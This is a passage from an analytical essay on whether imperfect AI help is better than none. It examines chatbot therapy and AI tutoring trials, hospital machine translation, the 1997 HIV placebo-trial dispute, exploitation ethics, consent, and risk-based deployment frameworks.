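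Comparison with a waiting list can still exaggerate a treatment's benefit. People who know help is coming may put off looking for it elsewhere or making changes themselves, and may be disappointed at having to wait. People given the chatbot know they are receiving something new, so they may expect to feel better and answer the questions accordingly. They also receive daily reminders to stop and think about their mood, which might help even if a much simpler program sent them.

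Suppose that waiting reduced one group's improvement by 1 point, and that attention and hope increased the other's by 1 point. Therabot's conversation would then account for only 1.5 points of the 3.5-point difference. These numbers are invented, and the real ones can't be determined from the trial. The researchers tried to keep contact with the two groups similar, but participants knew which group they were in. Heinz and colleagues call for future trials with an active control condition and a comparison with the same amount of in-person therapy. Comparing Therabot with a simple mood diary that has the same reminders, for instance, could show how much the conversation itself adds.

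The Therabot trial's safety record depends on staff oversight that ordinary users would not have. Staff reviewed every reply after Therabot sent it and contacted the participant if something was wrong. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct the chatbot, such as when it gave medical advice.

Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, or roughly 27,000 in all, so staff corrected about one reply in 2,000. But if each correction involved a different person, about one user in eight received a reply that needed correcting. Nobody knows how many of those replies would have done harm if left uncorrected. The trial tested a chatbot with staff correcting its replies. A company that released the chatbot without those staff would remove both the protection and the means of counting bad replies.

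### Extra lessons or AI?

The World Bank's trial in Edo State, Nigeria, had a more objective measure of success, because examiners know the right answers in advance. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which offered first-year senior secondary pupils twelve 90-minute English sessions after school in June and July 2024. Pupils worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. Teachers introduced each topic, supplied the first prompt and kept the pupils on task. The control group had only its normal lessons.

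Pupils who won a place in the programme scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English and 0.21 higher on the school's own end-of-year exam. The headline figure of 0.31 is for a total score that includes questions about AI and digital skills, which the programme had taught. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of such experiments, therefore leaves it out.

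The programme also gave pupils up to 18 more hours of English with a teacher in the room. The total benefit therefore has two parts:

programme − nothing = (programme − same sessions without AI) + (same sessions without AI − nothing)

The trial measured only the combined effect of the sessions and the AI on English scores, which was 0.24. The AI added 0.09 of that if the same sessions with textbooks would have raised scores by 0.15, and all of it if they would have had no effect.

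De Simone and colleagues doubt that teaching time explains the whole gain. Tutoring by people tends to have little effect unless it is one-to-one or in small groups, and these sessions had about 30 pupils. Their argument is reasonable but indirect. They recommend that future trials include additional groups to separate the effect of the chatbot from that of extra teaching time.

The result is also uncertain because only 64% of the programme group and 50% of the control group took the final test. The estimated effect stayed positive after a cautious correction for the missing pupils. Excluding one large school reduced the overall gain from 0.31 to 0.16.

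A newer trial in Sierra Leone avoids the problem of extra time. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, covered 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classrooms. Teachers in half the classrooms used Gemini in about half of their normal lessons for eight weeks. The other teachers received the same training but taught as usual. An outside organisation set the tests. Pupils in the Gemini classrooms gained 0.26 standard deviations more, though the 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49.

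The AI lessons replaced ordinary ones, so extra teaching time cannot explain the gain, but tablets, work in pairs and more structured lessons might explain part of it. Pupils who started with better maths gained more, and if that trend is a straight line, those who started about 1.3 standard deviations below average gained nothing.

Testing pupils without the AI can reveal harm that they don't notice while using it. The survey describes an experiment in which 839 Turkish pupils practised maths with plain GPT-4, with a version prompted to withhold direct answers, or with no AI, and then sat an exam without help. According to De Simone and colleagues, the experiment showed that AI can damage learning when pupils depend on it too heavily, and that the prompts designed to protect learning had better results.

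Where human tutors are available, researchers can compare the AI with them directly. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, did so with 165 British pupils. Pupils who had the AI's help solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, against 60.7% for those with human tutors alone. But expert tutors checked every AI message before sending it and could rewrite it, so the trial, like Therabot's, tested the AI and its supervisors together.

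### Borrowing these designs where there is no objective test

A trial could measure whether patients understood their instructions, even though no laboratory test can show that a Tigrinya page is correct. A hospital could randomise night shifts between its usual practice and a new translation tool, then use follow-up calls to check what patients understood. The callers should not know which group a patient was in. If 30% of patients misunderstood something important under usual practice, the hospital would need about 290 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 20%. It would need more if patients on the same shift tended to have similar results.

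That is far fewer than the 9,000 visits planned for the second Nairobi trial, because misunderstandings are more common than treatment failures. It would still be too many for a hospital with a handful of Tigrinya-speaking patients. The Nairobi results are also a reason for caution, since patients might understand their instructions better without recovering any faster.

Hospitals could also copy the silent version of AI Consult by running a translation tool in the background whenever a qualified translator is already translating a page. This would build a human baseline without giving any patient an unchecked translation, but only for languages in which the hospital sometimes has a translator.

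If a hospital introduces a machine translation tool and also asks nurses to spend ten minutes going through each page, it should include a group that gets the ten minutes with an interpreter but no machine translation. Otherwise it will have the same problem as the Edo trial. It should also count every error that staff correct during the trial as one that could have reached a patient.

Schools can measure part of the problem objectively by asking parents how many therapy sessions the translated plan promises, then comparing the answers with the English plan and the number of sessions the child received.

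Translation tools are much harder to evaluate in asylum claims, because officials have no independent test of whether someone faces persecution. The share of claims they accept can't replace such a test, since a tool that removed real contradictions from a statement would raise that share without making any decision more accurate. Researchers could still measure how much the translation matters by having a machine and a certified translator each translate the statements from closed claims, then giving the two versions at random to different caseworkers. If caseworkers refused more claims when they read the machine's version, the translation would be the cause, even though nobody knew which claims were true.

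## Is imperfect AI help better than none?

Imperfect AI help is better than none for some tasks and languages, and worse for others. This depends on how much damage the errors do and whether people would have had no help without the tool. Some philosophers doubt that being better than nothing is enough to justify an action.

### The case for imperfect help

People who can't get a service already suffer for it. *Beyond translation* (Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues, 2026) lists the risks for patients who don't speak the national language, including misdiagnosis, unsuitable treatment and preventable death, and notes that interpreters are often scarce, late or expensive. Anyone who wants to withhold AI translation because it makes mistakes has to say what these patients should use now instead.

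Delay also harms patients. Suppose a hospital sends 100 patients a month home with English sheets they can't read, and a translation tool would cut bad outcomes from 30% to 10%, as in the earlier invented example. Each month the hospital waits, 20 patients have bad outcomes that the tool would have prevented. A hospital that insists on professional quality could wait years, and it might never get that quality for Khmu.

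Proponents apply the argument beyond translation. *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine* argues that software that can hold a phone conversation lets health systems call whole populations they previously could not afford to reach. *To prevent deaths in childbirth, Kenyan moms turn to an AI* (Bouscaren, 2026) describes a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and newborns for people without access to a search engine.

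Critics may also be comparing AI with people who never make mistakes. Lehner and Yeo point out that experts tend to overestimate their own accuracy, and that after seeing an AI's error, they may wrongly feel sure they would have avoided it. In Seattle, 59% of the professionals' Chinese documents contained a clinically impactful error, so a patient who waits for a professional's document can't assume it will be safe.

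There is less evidence that imperfect help improves understanding. Kokorelias and colleagues state that any language assistance improves comprehension compared with ad hoc efforts. They cite the Seattle study, but it had raters compare translations and did not test patients' understanding, so the claim would need support from other research. The claim also compares assistance with ad hoc efforts rather than with no help. The 2026 survey of inpatients described earlier fits the claim but is too small to support it on its own.

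The article on voice agents cites a study of AI calls about bowel cancer screening, in which 18.2% of Spanish speakers opted in to a home test, compared with 7.1% of English speakers. The figures suggest that the software could engage Spanish speakers, but they don't show that a call works better than no call, because both groups got AI calls.

The harm from delay is also uncertain, because the 20 patients a month are lost only if the tool works. If the tool instead raised the rate of bad outcomes by 20 percentage points, launching it early would do as much harm as waiting does in the example. An expert can do a first check in about five hours, so for languages with an available expert, checking the tool before launch rarely means waiting for years.

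### When a wrong instruction is worse than an unreadable one

Some errors do more than fail to help. A patient who gets a fluent wrong dose may follow it and stop looking for help.

A simple calculation shows how common such errors can be before the tool does more harm than good. Let *N* be the chance of a bad outcome with no translation, *R* the chance with a right translation and *W* the chance with a wrong one. If a share *e* of pages is wrong, the tool lowers the overall rate of bad outcomes only when

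(1 − e) × R + e × W < N

which is the same as

e < (N − R) / (W − R)

Suppose *R* is 5% and *W* is 60%. If 30% of patients without the tool have a bad outcome, the tool helps on average as long as fewer than 45% of its pages are wrong. If most patients have a bilingual relative and only 12% of all patients have a bad outcome without the tool, the limit falls to 13%. A tool that gets 30% of its pages wrong would help the first group and harm the second.

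These numbers are invented, and hospitals can't simply compare the limits with the Seattle error rates. The professionals' Chinese documents would fail both tests, which suggests that a typical error in that study was less damaging than a *W* of 60% implies. To estimate *W*, a hospital would have to follow up patients who received a wrong page.

Defenders of the tool can reply that patients don't have to trust the translation blindly. The hospital could print the English beside it, so that a relative or pharmacist can compare the two, and add a number to call. This would help some patients but do little for those with nobody to ask.

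Direct evidence of false reassurance is harder to find. Kokorelias and colleagues cite a review in which patients often reported that even imperfect AI interpretation reassured them, while clinicians worried about errors. That reassurance could do harm when the translation is wrong. To look for this effect, a hospital could ask in its follow-up calls whether patients had shown the page to anyone or sought more help, then compare patients who got a machine translation with those who got only English.

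The danger also varies by question, even with the same tool. Bouscaren's report mentions two questions that come up in pregnancy, whether avocados are safe to eat and whether swelling is normal. A wrong answer about avocados would probably lead a woman to avoid a harmless food. But swelling can be a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure, so false reassurance could keep her from getting urgent care.

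### Would a cheap tool replace people?

A hospital might buy an AI translation tool for patients who have no interpreter and later use it for patients who do. It might also stop trying to hire interpreters because the gap no longer looks urgent.

In a 2025 memo, the US Attorney General suggested machine translation to federal agencies as a way to save money, which may give agencies a motive to replace interpreters. But this is not evidence that anyone lost an interpreter, and Children's Hospital Los Angeles kept its interpreters and had them correct the machine's drafts. The hospital studies of translation quality were not designed to track staffing. A researcher could measure displacement by counting the hours of professional interpreting per 100 patients who need it, before and after a hospital introduces a tool, and comparing the change with similar hospitals that have not introduced one.

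Withholding machine translation may not put much pressure on hospitals to provide professional interpreters. Li and colleagues found no sign that the use of these interpreters had improved in studies from 1997 to 2025, and for much of that time hospitals had no good machine translation. Interpreter use might have fallen without that pressure, but some patients who need an interpreter still don't get one.

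There could also be a net benefit even if AI displaced some qualified translators. In the earlier invented table, the printout prevented 20 bad outcomes per 100 patients who would otherwise have had no help, and caused 6 more per 100 than a qualified translator would. A hospital would have to move more than 333 other patients from translators to the printout for every 100 it newly served before total bad outcomes rose. If the unserved patients would have found some improvised help, that threshold falls to about 217. In a language the machine handles badly, there might be no benefit to offset the harm from displacement.

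Even if patients were better off in total, those who lost their translator would have a fair complaint. The hospital could avoid this by promising to keep its translators and use the time saved elsewhere. In the trial by Brewster and colleagues, correcting a draft took about 10 minutes less than translating the passage from scratch, or roughly 160 hours less over 1,000 passages. The hospital can spend the money this saves on a Somali translator, since a Spanish translator can't use the spare hours to do that work.

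### Who bears the errors?

Machine translation makes the most mistakes in languages whose speakers often have the least power to challenge its errors. Kokorelias and colleagues warn that if hospitals adopt machine translation as the default, the risk of error may shift onto patients who already face barriers to care. In the review they cite, back-translations of AI output in some non-European languages kept only 36% to 76% of the original meaning.

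Withdrawing the tool for Somali speakers while keeping it for Spanish speakers would protect Somali speakers from its errors but leave them without any written help. The hospital should withdraw the Somali version if it does more harm than good. But if it helps on balance, withdrawing it to make the two groups more equal would only make Somali speakers worse off.

The better remedy is to spend more on checking the languages where the machine is weakest, but hospitals have little financial reason to look for errors nobody has discovered. Kokorelias and colleagues add that it remains unclear who is responsible for a mistranslation, since the clinician, hospital, developer and regulator may all have played a part. A hospital could remove some of this doubt by keeping every page and accepting liability for any errors in it, so that patients could complain without having to work out who was at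 fault.

### The 1997 dispute over HIV trials

All of this takes the lack of a service as given. Medical researchers argued fiercely in the 1990s about whether they may do that.

A pregnant woman with HIV can pass the virus to her baby. By 1997, doctors in the United States recommended a course of the drug zidovudine (AZT), which greatly reduced the risk but cost about $800. Researchers working in poorer countries wanted to know whether a shorter, cheaper course would also work. In all but one of the trials then under way, they gave the control group a placebo.

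In *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World*, a 1997 editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Angell condemned trials that give the control group less than the best known treatment when an effective one exists. Angell argued that researchers are responsible for everyone in a trial, including the control group.

The directors of the two American agencies sponsoring the trials replied that women at the trial sites got no preventive treatment anyway, and that a placebo would show most quickly and reliably whether the new treatment improved on the "local standard of care". Angell called this appeal "a self-serving justification after the fact" and compared it with the defence of the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers observed 412 poor Black men with untreated syphilis from 1932 to 1972, even after penicillin became widely available. Defenders of the study said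 that the men would probably not have received treatment anyway.

The University Record's *Placebo-controlled trials on human subjects in developing countries draw criticism* reports that researchers defended the HIV trials by claiming that women given a placebo were no worse off than they would have been without the trials, and that the other women were better off. Peter Lurie, a leading critic of the trials, agreed that "those two statements are true" but said that whether they justified the trials was a separate matter.

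The first result came in February 1998. According to The New York Review of Books, the short course cost $50 and cut transmission by 40% to 50%. With $80,000, a country could give 100 women the long course or 1,600 women the short one. If 30% of untreated mothers passed on the virus, the long course could prevent at most 30 infections, even if it worked every time. Although imperfect, the short course would prevent about 192, using the lower estimate of its effect.

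A government deciding whether to buy the short course needed to know whether it worked better than nothing, which a placebo group would show directly. But that doesn't settle whether it was ethical for researchers to leave women untreated to find out. Angell thought that, with some ingenuity, a study could often be both ethical and scientifically sound. *Racist exploitation or exploitation of racism?* criticized the argument about trial methods for ignoring that treatments existed but were unaffordable. On that view, the lack of treatment was partly a result of prices and budgets, which people can change.

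The dispute never produced an agreed rule. *Can context justify an ethical double standard for clinical research* describes how the Declaration of Helsinki, a set of principles for medical research, came to require comparison with the best current method where a proven one exists. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics and other bodies rejected an absolute rule and allowed exceptions with a sound scientific reason. In *Researchers’ First Duty Is to the Participants* (2016), Srinivasan, Loff and colleagues were still objecting to a trial of cervical cancer screening that began in Mumbai in 1997. One group got no screening, and the researchers counted deaths from the disease until 2015. Srinivasan and colleagues said many studies had already shown that the screening method worked. The trial's defenders had argued that a group without treatment can be acceptable if the local health system has a reasonable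 chance of adopting the method.

An American hospital has a weaker excuse for offering nothing than the HIV researchers had. The trial countries often could not afford $800 per woman, but translating a discharge note costs far less, and the hospital is legally required to provide language help. The case is different for a Khmu speaker who arrives at night when no phone line has a Khmu interpreter, because the hospital could not get a translator that night at any price.

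The dispute also affects how hospitals should test translation tools. If a hospital randomises night shifts between a new tool and its usual English sheet, the control group gets less than the law requires. The hospital could greatly reduce this problem by having an interpreter go through the instructions aloud with every patient before discharge. The trial would then measure what a written translation adds to that conversation. The follow-up caller could correct any remaining misunderstanding.

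### The non-worseness claim

The philosophical version of "better than nothing" comes from work on exploitation, which means taking unfair advantage of someone. The political philosopher Alan Wertheimer discussed what is now called the non-worseness claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines it as the claim that dealing with someone can't be morally worse than having nothing to do with them if four conditions hold. The table applies these conditions to translation.

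| Condition | When it might fail |
|---|---|
| The helper has a right not to help at all | A hospital with a legal duty to provide language help |
| Both sides benefit | A patient whose page gives the wrong dose |
| Both sides consent | A patient who doesn't know that a machine wrote the page |
| Nobody else is worse off | A patient who loses an interpreter because the hospital now has a tool |

The standard example is a trader who sells generators at inflated prices after a natural disaster. Most people blame the trader and not the neighbour who stayed at home, although the trader's customers are better off and the neighbour helped nobody. If the claim is right, blaming only the trader seems unfair. A volunteer who offers refugees a free translation app could make a similar defence, and has a better motive.

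The condition about benefit is ambiguous when help is risky. A patient may benefit from being offered help that is worth the risk, yet be harmed if her translated page is wrong. Defenders could say that it is enough for the help to be worth the risk, since doctors offer risky treatments on the same basis. But doctors usually have some idea of the odds, and for many languages nobody has measured the odds of a bad translation.

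Most theorists of exploitation, including Wertheimer, doubt the claim. One objection is that a person who is free not to act may still have to act properly once they start. A dentist who could have turned a patient away still may not fit a shoddy crown, even if the patient agrees to it and would otherwise have none. Similarly, a hospital might be free not to open a clinic but still have a duty to communicate safely with the patients it admits.

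There may also be better options than the two being compared. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a shop that sells a snow shovel for $30 when the normal price is $15. The buyer is better off than with no shovel but worse off than with a fair sale, which the shop could easily have offered. Likewise, a raw printout may be better than an English sheet but worse than a corrected draft. This objection fails only when the better option is unavailable.

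Even if poor help is no worse than neglect, that need not excuse the poor help. Either the help is less wrong than it seemed or the neglect is more wrong, and the second seems more plausible for a hospital that has left Somali speakers without translations for years.

None of these objections shows that governments should ban imperfect help. The philosopher Allen Wood warned that a ban can leave vulnerable people worse off than exploitation would, because it doesn't address the need that made them vulnerable. He proposed giving them resources instead, which in hospitals would mean paying for translators.

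A ban sometimes leads to a better offer, especially when the seller has no competitors. A patient at 2 a.m. can't shop around for discharge instructions, so forbidding unchecked AI translations might push the hospital to pay someone to check them, or it might push the hospital back to handing out instructions in English. Regulators can find out which happens by counting translated pages before and after a rule takes effect, and should do so before assuming that a strict rule protects patients.

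### Can people consent to help they cannot judge?

This argument depends largely on consent. *Exploitation's grounding problem* argues that valid consent can make an unfair but beneficial deal permissible. But it is hard to know whether a person who can't judge the help has given valid consent.

Patients can consent to help whose quality they can't judge. Few can assess a surgeon's technique, but they can consent to an operation because other people have trained the surgeon and recorded how such operations turn out. A patient could rely on a translation tool in the same way if somebody competent had tested it in her language and told her the result. If nobody has tested it, the hospital can honestly say only that the translation may contain serious mistakes and that nobody knows how often they occur. She can still accept that risk, but only if she knows that it is unknown.

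Not telling people that AI was used is harder to defend. The earlier version of the encyclopedia entry says that fraud invalidates consent, and gives the example of a seller who turns back a car's odometer from 90,000 miles to 50,000. A hospital that hands over a machine translation without comment has not lied, but the patient may reasonably assume that a human translated it. Asylum seekers have even less chance to consent when the Home Office uses AI to summarise their interviews, because officials don't specifically tell them that it does.

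The patient also has to understand the warning. If the hospital translates it with the same machine, the translation may be wrong too. A professional can translate one short warning in advance, even into Tigrinya, and record it for people who can't read. The hospital can then reuse it for every patient who speaks the language.

Some critics worry that desperate people can't refuse an offer, which would make it coercive. Brock (2002), in *Ethical Issues in Clinical Trials in Third World Countries*, rejected that worry about the HIV trials. On a common account, coercion means threatening to make someone worse off than some baseline, so an offer that only adds an option is not coercive. That conclusion depends on the baseline, though. If the law entitles a patient to an interpreter and the hospital tells her to take the printout or go without, it is threatening to withhold something she has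 a right to.

Angell argued that informed consent is not enough protection when researchers have so much more knowledge and authority than their subjects. This seems true in hospitals too. A frightened patient will probably sign whatever the doctor gives her, so her signature can't replace a test of the AI tool.

### Conditions for deployment

Kokorelias and colleagues propose limiting AI by task. Their framework covers both written translation and spoken interpreting.

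| Risk | Examples | Use of AI | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Appointments, general information | Allowed with basic checks | Confirm the language and that the text is understandable |
| Moderate | Routine discharge instructions, standard leaflets | Allowed if a clinician or other staff member verifies it | Ask the patient to explain it back, record the tool used, get a bilingual check if feasible |
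| High | Consent, complex diagnoses, mental health, end-of-life care | Only to support documentation or review | Use a professional interpreter, and defer to the interpreter if understanding is uncertain |

The framework is practical, but it is too lenient on discharge instructions. The words "if feasible" would allow a doctor who reads no Tigrinya to approve a Tigrinya page after a machine-translated conversation with the patient, and the same error could go unnoticed in both translations. The American rule on review by a qualified translator is stricter. The paper is also inconsistent, because its conclusion calls discharge instructions low-risk.

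The table does not distinguish between languages either, though Kokorelias and colleagues say elsewhere that hospitals should validate accuracy locally before using AI. If hospitals validated each language separately, routine instructions might pass in Spanish and fail in Somali, while appointment reminders passed in both.

Having an AI tool refer people to a human helps only if a suitable person is available. Telling staff to call an interpreter when they are unsure doesn't help if no interpreter speaks the patient's language. Hospitals could share a small group of on-call speakers and publish how quickly a patient can reach one. If the wait is usually two days, the tool should not give advice about symptoms that need attention within hours.

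A hospital should also set a date to review its permission to use the tool. Having no alternative no longer justifies using it once an interpreter or a better tool becomes available, and without a review date, the hospital might not check whether one has.

Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, offers a more demanding proposal for spoken systems. Hussein works at SIMAD University in Somalia and published the proposal in October 2026. It covers six areas:

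- recognising the spoken words that matter clinically
- preserving what the patient meant
- giving advice that fits local medical care
- spotting danger and passing the patient to a person who can realistically respond
- making sure the patient understands the spoken answer and can act on it
- governing the system as a whole.

Before testing, the developer defines exactly what the system is for, and clinicians decide which failures are critical. The developer then collects evidence in each area. Some requirements are safety gates, which the system must pass however well it does elsewhere. Hussein sets no universal thresholds, because the right ones depend on the task and its risks.

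The proposal illustrates this with a hypothetical assistant that follows up with Somali-speaking patients after surgery. The assistant does well on average but misses a warning sign, which alone could block its deployment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it correctly handles all 190 ordinary test calls and 8 of the 10 in which a patient describes signs of a serious infection. Its overall score is 99%, but it has missed a fifth of the patients who most needed help. A gate that requires it to catch every serious infection would block its deployment.

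Passing such a gate with only ten difficult calls would be weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, testers would need about 300 calls with no misses to support a claim that the assistant misses fewer than 1% of serious infections. They could write most of these calls themselves, with Somali-speaking clinicians and patients helping to make them realistic.

A strict safety requirement may leave patients with no follow-up call at all. The hospital could instead give the assistant a narrower job, such as asking whether anything is wrong and passing every "yes" to a Somali-speaking nurse. This would create more work for the nurse, but the assistant would no longer have to decide which symptoms are serious. The assistant would still need testing, because it could mishear the answer.

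Hussein describes the framework as an untested proposal, so nobody yet knows whether hospitals could apply it or whether it would improve patients' health. Moorfields Eye Hospital in London is due to host a multilingual trial of a similar system, Dora, a voice assistant that phones patients after cataract surgery. *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* describes a two-hour session in which seven Turkish speakers discussed their experiences of eye care and assessed a recorded call. Feedback from seven people can reveal confusing wording before the trial begins, but not how often Dora would miss a patient whose eye is in danger.
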